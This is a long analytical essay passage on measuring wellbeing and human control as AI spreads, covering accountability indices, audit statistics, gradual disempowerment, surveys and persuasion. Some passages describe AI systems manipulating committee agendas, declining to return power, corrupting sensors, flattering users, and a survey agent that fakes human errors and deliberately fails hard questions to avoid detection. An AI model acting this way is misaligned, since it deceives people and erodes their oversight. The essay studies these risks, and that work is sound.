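V-Dem measures the means of correcting governments with three *accountability indices*, which rely on expert coding. Vertical accountability is the power of citizens to remove a government through elections and political parties. Horizontal accountability is the power of other state bodies, such as courts, parliaments and ombudsmen, to question and restrain it. Diagonal accountability is the power of journalists, campaign groups and active citizens, who cannot dismiss a minister themselves, to give voters and judges the evidence to act. For example, a regional newspaper provides diagonal accountability when it reports a failed harvest, and voters provide vertical accountability when they vote against the state government that ignored it.

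Scoring the three separately is useful because a country can lose one and keep the others. For example, a president may win a fair election and then fill the courts with loyalists. However, the indices describe the means available for correcting a government, and a country can score high even if nobody uses them or, as in Malawi, the government is too poor to respond. The indices also matter less if people lose influence over the institutions concerned, for example as AI takes over more of the work.

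A deeper limitation is that accountability helps people who can vote, publish or organize. In the decades before the Civil War, white American men could vote out their government, yet nearly four million people were enslaved by 1860. The government answered to voters, and many of them wanted slavery to continue.

Elizabeth Anderson's account of British abolition shows how people can force those with much more power to correct a mistake. In her account, protest overcame the moral bias of the powerful where argument had failed. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, campaigners sent Parliament mass petitions and boycotted sugar grown by slaves. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano published accounts of their lives, and enslaved people in the Caribbean revolted. These actions made slavery harder to ignore and provided evidence against the claim that enslaved people were content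 or unfit for freedom.

Anderson also treats social change as a kind of experiment, in which people try living by a new rule and learn from the results. After emancipation, people could compare the predictions of slavery's defenders with what happened, though the results were still open to dispute. Sugar production fell in Jamaica, which planters considered a failure, but many freed people had left the plantations to farm for themselves. The correction was also incomplete, since Parliament paid £20 million to compensate slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

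Some historians give economic change more of the credit for abolition. If they are right, abolition is weaker evidence that protest corrects moral bias. But Anderson's account still suggests asking in surveys whether the people with the least power can complain safely, and whether anything changes when they do. Researchers could put these questions to prisoners, migrant workers and patients in psychiatric hospitals, whose answers would barely affect a national average.

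### Estimating errors that nobody found

Measures of correctability based on recorded errors have the same ambiguity as human rights reports, since a rise can reflect more mistakes or better detection:

recorded errors = actual errors × share detected.

If a government knows that others will judge it by how many errors it records, the easiest way to improve its score is to stop looking for errors.

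Two independent audits can help to separate the number of errors from the share detected. Imagine that two auditors separately check the same year's decisions by a benefits office. The first finds 30 wrong decisions, the second finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. The second auditor has therefore found 12 of the first auditor's 30, or 40%. If she found 40% of all the errors, her 40 imply a total of 100. In general,

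estimated total = (errors in first audit × errors in second audit) / errors in both.

Together, the auditors found 30 + 40 − 12 = 58 different errors, so an estimated 42 remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Now suppose that both auditors find 50% more errors the following year. The overlap between their lists shows which explanation is more likely.

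| | First audit | Second audit | In both | Estimated total | Unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 40 | 12 | 100 | 42 |
| Second year, if detection improved | 45 | 60 | 27 | 100 | 22 |
| Second year, if errors increased | 45 | 60 | 18 | 150 | 63 |

The method assumes that both auditors examine the same set of decisions and that nobody corrects or adds any in between. It also assumes that they use the same definition of an error, make no false accusations, and can tell when they have found the same case. Chance also matters with numbers this small, so the true total in the first year could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 130.

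The audits must also be independent, meaning that finding an error in one does not change the chance of finding it in the other. If the first auditor passes tips to the second and the overlap rises from 12 to 24, the estimate falls from 100 to 50. If they divide the files between them and the overlap falls to 4, the estimate rises to 300.

Finally, the errors should be about equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others well hidden, both auditors will tend to find the obvious ones, and the large overlap will make the estimate too low. In the extreme case, the office could have kept files containing 50 more errors from both auditors, and the estimate would still be 100. A third list can help statisticians adjust for some of the dependence between the other two, as it did when Peru's truth commission compared several lists of victims to estimate how many people had died in the country's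 internal conflict. But even with more lists, the estimate will leave out cases that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

This is why auditors cannot count the wrongs that worry Williams. Two Roman auditors might have agreed closely on how many slaves an estate had failed to declare, but neither would have counted slavery itself as an error. Auditors from different cultures would share fewer blind spots, but they would also disagree about what counts as an error, and the formula works only if they agree on that.

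### Correction towards bad ends

A society can be good at correcting what it sees as mistakes and still become worse. In 1850, the US Congress strengthened the law on fugitive slaves because slaveholders complained that too many people were escaping to free states. Legislators had noticed that a policy was failing, debated it and changed it, so this would count as a success if we measured only how quickly they responded.

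Flexibility has the same problem. Williams recommends sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it. They would be useful for a policy like Prohibition, which the United States wrote into its constitution and took almost 14 years to repeal. But a sunset clause on the abolition of slavery would give supporters of slavery a regular chance to bring it back. Some protections should be hard to remove, and deciding which ones requires a view about what is right as well as how to correct mistakes.

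MacAskill's list partly covers a society's capacity to correct its mistakes by including reflection and debates in which better arguments win. New evidence can show which side had the better argument about a harvest forecast or a psychology experiment. But an assessor who scored a country on whether better arguments were winning its moral disputes would mostly be recording whether its people had come to agree with the assessor. Checking whether people harmed by a policy can challenge it is more practical, although farmed animals and future generations cannot do so for themselves.

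Correctability also does not make up for present harm. Williams is willing to consider less privacy, more austere lives and less medical care for the elderly if these would speed up moral and scientific progress, but he concedes that such measures might themselves be wrongs that need reversing. Some harms cannot be reversed. A government that ends a famine after a year has corrected its mistake faster than China's did, but it cannot undo the deaths of the people who starved. A measure of correctability should therefore be reported beside measures of how people live now, but not averaged with them, because an average would let a promise of future improvement offset present suffering.

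## Measuring human influence as AI spreads

People can correct a society's mistakes only if they have some influence over its institutions. Votes and newspapers give them some of this influence. They also have it because economies and governments need them to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, but AI could reduce that need.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and with it control of their civilization, without any AI rebelling or any sudden leap in what AI can do. They call this slow loss of influence *gradual disempowerment*.

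### How being needed protects people

People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting companies, but Kulveit and colleagues think the less visible influence people have because institutions need them may matter more. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have that money because companies need their work.

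Governments also need people. They have invested in schools partly because they wanted skilled workers and capable soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has had a similar safeguard, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and would lose little by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people. Competition makes the change hard to resist, because a company that insists on slow human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from rivals. Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, those people rely on it for income when it no longer needs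 their taxes.

In the extreme version of this future, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford necessities. Existing measures would detect that, but they are much less likely to detect the milder version, in which people lose influence while staying comfortable.

### How wellbeing could rise at the same time

An invented country shows the difficulty. All figures are dollars per person.

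| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Wages | 24,000 | 18,000 |
| Income from savings and property | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Government payments, funded by taxes on AI companies | 0 | 36,000 |
| Total household income | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Household income doubles. If national income rises in line with output, the income score in the HDI goes from 0.905 to its maximum of 1. The World Happiness Report's equation would predict a gain of about 0.3 points on the ladder. These improvements could be real, but labour's share of output has fallen from 60% to 15%, and 60% of household income now comes from payments the government could cut.

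Measures of government might look just as good. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services, where elections continue but politicians rely on AI to advise on, draft and explain laws. Its citizens would probably report high satisfaction with public services, an indicator on the UN dashboard. V-Dem's experts could truthfully report clean elections and a parliament free to question ministers, even if neither ministers nor parliament understood the government's decisions.

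### Objections to the argument

Governments may not look after people only because they need them. Many democracies pay generous pensions to people who no longer work. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and remains strongly democratic, although it was already a democracy when it found the oil. These cases suggest that good institutions can outlast some of the dependence on citizens that helped create them. They are limited evidence about AI, because these societies still need most adults to work.

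*Gradual disempowerment*, by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers addressing global problems, lists several other objections. Advanced AI might help people solve the problem. The loss of influence might be real but fall far short of a catastrophe. It might even be good, if people lived happily in a society managed expertly by benevolent AI systems, or if humanity freely decided to hand control to AI successors it considered worthy.

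The last objection depends on what makes a life go well. A hedonist would find nothing missing from the happy, well-managed society, but Nussbaum would, because her list of capabilities includes control over one's political and material surroundings. Even a hedonist has reason to worry that the arrangement wouldn't last, because people who had lost their influence could do little if the managers stopped being benevolent. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

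### What to count

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each part of society, and the website *Tracking AI Influence* is an attempt to gather some of them in one place. The table lists the main proposals, with a difficulty each would face.

| Area | Proposed indicators | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; a separate share for AI | Accounts would have to separate AI's contribution from that of other capital |
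| Business decisions | Share of major decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending without supervision | A person may sign a decision that AI made |
| Culture | Share of popular content made mainly by AI; how common and deep relationships with AI are | Many works have both human and AI authors |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policy and security | Laws were complex before AI |
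| Links between areas | AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation | Much lobbying is private |

Labour's share of national income is the easiest measure of human influence to obtain, since it comes from existing national accounts. But a fall could be caused by higher rents or stronger monopolies rather than AI, and people can also keep economic power as owners. Kulveit and colleagues caution against relying on ownership, citing England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

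Wages could also give a late warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones. Someone who watched only wages would see them rise for much of the transition.

The share of decisions made by AI seems closer to what matters, but it depends on how analysts count. If a programmer decides to build a booking site and an AI system makes 99 choices about how to build it, AI has made 99% of the decisions, yet the site exists because the programmer wanted it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 sessions with a coding tool from the company, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while its AI model, Claude, made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew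 more about the subject. A large AI share can therefore reflect a person's expertise rather than a loss of control.

### How people can keep their votes and lose control

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have tried to define influence by who can settle a decision. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a question by agreeing. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would end that power. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

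Suppose three residents run a town's budget committee by majority vote. The town then adds AI systems with one vote each, and the residents keep their votes.

| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Of these, humans only | Of these, AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 residents | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 residents, 2 AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 residents, 4 AI systems | 4 | 35 | 0 | 1 |

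With two AI systems on the committee, the residents can still pass a budget by themselves, but only if they all agree. With four, the residents cannot pass anything without AI support, while the AI systems can pass anything without the residents. If the four are copies of one model and always vote alike, the residents' votes never change the result. One coalition then effectively decides everything, the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify.

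Towns could also reduce human influence by removing residents from the committee. A third way, *agenda control*, requires neither step. Suppose the original three residents can afford one project and rank the options like this.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | Clinic | School | Road |
| Femi | School | Road | Clinic |
| Greta | Road | Clinic | School |

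In votes between two options, the clinic beats the school, the school beats the road, and the road beats the clinic, each by two votes to one. An AI secretary with no vote can therefore choose the winner by setting the order of the votes, because the option left out of the first vote always wins the second. If the secretary puts the clinic against the school first, for example, the clinic wins and then loses to the road.

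Manipulating the order of votes works only when preferences run in a circle like this, but an AI secretary could also leave a popular option off the list. Any two residents would still form a majority, so an auditor who looked only at the voting rules would find nothing wrong. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people would not know about options they never saw.

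Moon and Boudreaux's framework is clearest for committees with known rules. It is harder to apply to a market, where millions of separate purchases determine wages and prices without a vote. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions, such as military ones. A minimum would help against the first two routes, but a person who approved whatever an AI system proposed would satisfy it.

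They also want organizations to test whether they could return decisions to people. Boudreaux gives three reasons this might become impossible: the AI systems in control might not give power back, people might have lost the skills, and removing AI from many connected institutions could be very costly. A hospital could check for lost skills by having its staff plan a week's operations without AI.

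### When use of AI is a sign of lost power

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, objects that many proposed metrics do not distinguish uses of AI that give people power from uses that take it away. For example, people who have AI write all their code may be getting more of what they want. One reader compares this with the piano, which lets a composer do things that are impossible with the voice alone. But the post also imagines an AI system that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, to show that having a powerful tool is not enough if a person doesn't know how to use it.

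Anthropic's estimate of Claude's role in the company's research is a good test of this objection. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as part of an effort to show the public how far AI is building its own successors.

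To produce the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that Claude could do most of the work from a general instruction while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. Using Claude to rate Claude also raises the question of whether such evidence can be trusted.

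Two laboratories could report the same 26% even if people had much more control in one than in the other. In the first, researchers choose the questions, understand the results and often stop projects they dislike. In the second, Claude proposes the next experiment and the staff approve it because they can no longer follow the reasoning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code, from research, which includes deciding what to pursue. AI could lead more of the engineering while people kept full control. If Claude also chose the goals, and managers could neither explain nor reverse its choices, the same percentage would be evidence that people had lost power.

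Figures on supervision help interpret the estimate. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the highest priority, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. That may be enough if the monitors select the right transcripts, but human control then depends heavily on other AI systems.

Outsiders have had difficulty judging the situation. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Even people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

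### Testing whether people are still in charge

The post suggests supplementing figures on AI use with evidence about what people can predict and do. Researchers could ask a laboratory's staff to forecast which experiment an AI system will run next, and then redirect the system towards a different aim. Frequent failures would suggest the staff were watching the work more than directing it. Interviews could add what the records leave out, such as whether anyone feels able to say no.

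Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions AI handles. Override rates are ambiguous on their own. If a planning officer rejected 10% of an AI system's recommendations last year and 2% this year, the system may have improved, or the officer may have stopped reading the recommendations.

Auditors can separate these explanations by testing whether the officer approves recommendations without scrutiny. Suppose they secretly add 20 clearly bad recommendations to the officer's files, with safeguards to stop them taking effect. An officer who rejects 18 is still checking the files, but if the number is only 3, most approvals are being given without a check. A reader of the post replies that such tests focus on failures auditors expect. They may also miss an office where people notice mistakes but fear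 the legal consequences of acting, or act too slowly. Auditors would therefore need to follow some of the rejected files to see whether the decision changed.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the main source of evidence from ordinary users. It studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study covers a narrower kind of disempowerment than that paper, in which people come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really theirs, or act against their own values.

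One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a more capable one rated the rest. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, the main ratings measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

| Type | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
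| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's belief that spies are following them | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | A user relies on Claude's moral verdicts about a partner | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | A user sends romantic messages that Claude wrote word for word | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users sent messages that Claude had written and later said "it wasn't me" or wished they had followed their own intuition.

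Such rare events are hard to count accurately. On a four-level scale, the model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. But if it wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the reported figure for beliefs. The study probably missed some cases too. The first screen missed about a tenth of relevant conversations, and people who regret following advice may never return to tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their figures for actual disempowerment a probable lower bound, and warn against treating any of the rates as precise.

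To look for a trend, they examined over 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of this, because the rates also rose within those subjects. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

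Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. This held even when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted against their values, perhaps because many of them already regretted it. A satisfaction survey taken right after such a conversation could therefore record harm as a benefit, and a company that trained its models to earn high ratings might encourage that harm.

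The study covers one company's product and treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether people lose influence over months or years. It also did not set out to measure how often AI helps people understand their situation or act on their values. Anthropic's summary of the study describes Claude's influence on personal matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases. A low rate would not refute Kulveit and colleagues either, since workers can hold accurate beliefs and act on their own values while their employers stop needing them.

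More recently, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in depth and found that people's sense of gaining agency shaped how they used AI. This supports the objection that heavy use can give people power, but the high ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study are a reason to check such impressions against what people can do. Researchers could interview the same users a year later and ask which decisions made with AI they still consider their own.

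## Whether the readings could be trusted in a world shaped by AI

AI could change what the measures show without changing how well people live. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is an early statement of this worry. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that raise a score, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure. Christiano contrasts improving people's reported life satisfaction with helping them live a good life. In his scenario, law enforcement makes people feel safer, but eventually does so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. The UN dashboard includes feeling safe after dark as an indicator, so it would record this as progress.

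*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that the scenario is probable enough to be worth worrying about. In the comments under Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argues that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo such manipulation. But the measures could mislead even if no AI system tries to deceive anyone.

Suppose a country's average life satisfaction rises from 6.5 to 7.5 as AI spreads. People's lives may have improved. But AI programs may have answered the survey, or people may have changed their idea of a good life to fit the one they have. The survey may also leave out those whose lives got worse.

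### Surveys answered by AI

Researchers who use online surveys assume that a coherent answer comes from a person. To test this, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in surveys, described in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. The agent uses OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. It answers as a person with an invented age, income, education and home state, keeps its earlier answers in memory, and imitates human reading times and typing errors. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts at questions designed to catch bots and careless people. It also refused 97.7% of tasks that are too hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, which would have exposed it as an AI if it had completed them.

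When Westwood added one sentence telling the agent never to answer in a way that was negative towards China, the share of answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. He also found that in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging about 1,600 respondents, between 10 and 52 biased answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

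Averages on a wellbeing scale are harder to shift, but false answers can still move them. If 1,000 people give an average of 6.5, adding 50 false answers of 10 raises it to 6.67. In the World Happiness Report, where many countries have similar averages, that change could move a country up several places in the ranking. The report's own data are safer because Gallup's interviewers speak to people in person or by telephone.

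Westwood showed that the attack is possible but did not show that it is common. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents on seven platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five tests that best separated the two groups. In person, 2.4% of people failed at least one of the five. Online, the share of respondents who did ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Some of the online failures may have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers.

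The same researchers asked an expert who knew the tests to build an agent that could pass them, and the tests never caught it. But the agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for each $1 payment. That loss would deter someone who wanted the payment, but not a government that wanted a better score. Faking 52 answers would cost about $324, plus the cost of getting false accounts onto the platform.

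In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a Prolific-funded study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its detector.

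The two studies used different tests, so their rates are not directly comparable, but both found by far the most suspect answers on MTurk. Dishonest people may be a bigger problem than AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research that traced apparent bots to people in other countries who filled in surveys for money.

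Real participants can also use AI for part of a survey. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This is a reason to distrust written answers about what people value, though it doesn't prove that the participants used a chatbot.

### When experts consult the same model

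AI could make expert coding less reliable. V-Dem relies on several experts per country partly because their individual errors tend to cancel out. If the experts all ask the same language model to summarize the year's events, they may repeat the same mistakes.

Suppose five experts score an election from 0 to 100, and each is typically wrong by about 10 points. If their errors are independent, a simple average of their scores is typically wrong by about 4.5 points. If half the variance in their errors comes from a shared AI source, the average is typically wrong by about 7.7 points. But the experts also disagree less, so a statistician who assumed their errors were independent would report a typical error of only about 3.2 points and conclude that the score had become more reliable. V-Dem's model is more sophisticated than a simple average, but shared AI errors would be as hard for it to correct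 as drift in the experts' standards. Asking experts which AI tools they used would help reveal the problem.

### How AI changes people's opinions

Even when every answer comes from a person, AI may have influenced what that person thinks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Nineteen language models tried to persuade people of positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

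People who talked with an AI model moved an average of 9.4 points towards its position, compared with people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at first. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Models persuaded people best by giving them many factual claims, but changes that made a model more persuasive often made it less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point to its persuasive effect. The same argument can therefore shift a whole population in one direction, and measuring a larger sample will not remove a shift that everyone shares.

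Other researchers tested persuasion during real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, using chatbots that argued for one side or the other (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain caution that participants were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and that nobody measured how they voted. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would sit through long political arguments with a chatbot in ordinary life.

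None of these experiments tried to change people's satisfaction with their lives or their government, but similar methods might. If a state's AI assistant persuaded citizens that a six-month wait for surgery was normal, satisfaction with public services could rise while the waits stayed the same. People have always adapted their preferences to their circumstances, but in this case the state would be shaping those preferences on purpose.

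### How flattery changes people's standards

AI can also change people's judgements by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When readers of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

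In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a non-flattering one. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people trusted flattering models more and preferred them. The Global Flourishing Study asks people whether they always act to promote good, so flattery might raise its character scores while making people less willing to make amends.

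However, longer experiments do not show a general rise in satisfaction. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. The flattering group was less satisfied with real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The groups did not differ significantly in time spent with others, intellectual humility or how people rated themselves against the average person.

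The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. If so, a survey could show relationships getting worse even though the friends had not changed. AI can therefore make a reading too low as well as too high. But the amount of time friends spend together is a poor measure of the quality of that time, so the relationships may also have got worse.

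Two other trials also give little reason to expect AI to inflate wellbeing scores. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% said they had followed its advice, but their wellbeing did not improve. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 992 people sought relationship advice from AI on five consecutive days. Repeated use was the main reason they changed their views of how competent, useful and close to them the AI was, whether or not it had any information about them. So far, the evidence that AI changes particular opinions is stronger than the evidence that it makes people say their lives are good.

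### How a shared adviser can lock in a mistake

People influence AI as well, because companies train new models partly on what people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how this loop could entrench a false belief. In the model, many users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each collects evidence, tells an AI adviser what they believe, and hears its summary of everyone's beliefs. The users treat the summary as new evidence, although it already includes their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The adviser then learns from the beliefs that result.

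In the model, the group becomes confident in a false belief if

number of users × weight the adviser gives each user × weight each user gives the adviser > 1.

A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users and weights of 0.05 and 0.1, multiplying the number of users by both weights gives 0.5, and the group finds the truth. If both weights are 0.2, the product is 4, and the group fails to find the truth even though everyone keeps collecting honest evidence. With millions of users, even tiny weights could cause this failure, but people also tend to give each individual less weight in a larger group.

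Qiu and colleagues then used a language model to simulate 100 people, who consulted an adviser that could see everyone's opinions. On all four topics tested, opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the adviser.

Qiu and colleagues also analysed about 838,000 real conversations between users and ChatGPT models over a year. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could test. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety showed a loss after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers do not know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

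If the loop is real, surveys will have trouble detecting it, because people agree with one another whether they have found the right answer or locked in the wrong one. MacAskill's condition that better arguments should win would appear to be met in both cases.

### Those whom the measures leave out

A survey can be accurate, and its respondents can have sound standards, yet it can still miss others who are doing badly. Wellbeing surveys already leave out farmed animals, and household surveys miss people locked up in factories. AI systems might become another omission, possibly a very large one.

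Nobody knows whether an AI system can have a good or bad life. Some philosophers think experience depends only on how a system processes information, so a computer could have it. Others think it requires a living body. The answer also depends on what wellbeing is. A hedonist would say an AI system has wellbeing only if it can feel pleasure or pain. A desire theorist might say it has wellbeing if it wants things. An objective list theorist would have to decide whether knowledge is good for something that may feel nothing.

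An AI model's statement that it is happy or suffering is weak evidence that it feels either, because the statement could come from its instructions or from the human writing it learned from. When Westwood told his agent to act as a person aged 88, it explained an answer by writing, "I'm a grandmother age 88 and I had three children". The unreliability of such statements doesn't show that a model feels nothing. Researchers could check whether a system gives up something it otherwise pursues to avoid what it says it dislikes. But training could produce that behaviour too, so the result would be weaker evidence than a hen's choice to leave a crowded cage.

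Counting AI systems is also difficult. Suppose 10 million people each gain one point of wellbeing, while companies run 100 million copies of a model that each have a wellbeing of −1, if they have any. If p is the probability that the copies can suffer, and each counts as much as a person, the expected change in millions of points is

10 − 100p.

The total falls if p is above 10%. But if all the copies together count as one subject, they barely change the total, even when p is 100%. The result depends at least as much on what counts as one individual as on whether AI can feel.

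A national well-being average that leaves out AI systems could hide enormous suffering, but if it includes them, a company could raise the score by running a billion copies of a model trained to rate its own well-being highly. It would be safer to report any evidence about AI welfare separately, along with the assumptions behind it.

### What an independent check adds

A good reading is evidence of a good world only if it would be less likely in a bad one. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

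new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading in a good world / chance of the reading in a bad world).

Suppose the world is equally likely to be going well or badly. Suppose also that an online survey has a 90% chance of giving a good reading if the world is going well, and that AI has distorted the answers so much that the chance is the same if the world is going badly. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a good reading leaves the probability that the world is going well at 50%.

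Now suppose nurses weigh children in randomly chosen villages. They also have a 90% chance of a good result in a good world, but only a 30% chance in a bad one, because nobody has distorted the scales. The ratio is 3, and a good result raises the probability of a good world to 75%. A bad result would be more informative. It has a 10% chance in a good world and a 70% chance in a bad one, so it would lower the probability of a good world to 12.5%.

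The 30% applies only to certain kinds of bad world, because a source of evidence is independent only in relation to particular harms. Weighing children could reveal hunger that a false survey had hidden, but not the suffering of hens or a loss of political freedom. For those harms, the chance of a good result would be close to 90% again, and the nurses' figures would provide almost no evidence.

Researchers could estimate the percentages from past cases. For example, if the check had given a good result in 6 of 20 cases that later investigations showed to have gone badly, the estimate would be 30%. Past cases may be a poor guide to a world with much more capable AI.

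### Safeguards and how they could fail

Physical measurements, such as a child's weight, are hard for an AI to change by persuasion, and satellites can check economic growth figures by recording light at night. But sensors can be corrupted. In the comments under Christiano's essay, Shulman quotes Christiano's earlier warning that controlling what sensors show can be easier than making the world good. Christiano replies that most ways of corrupting sensors would leave hints that a weaker AI could recognize, although he expects this defence to fail eventually. People with simple instruments, sent to places chosen at random on the day, would be harder to fool than a fixed network of cameras.

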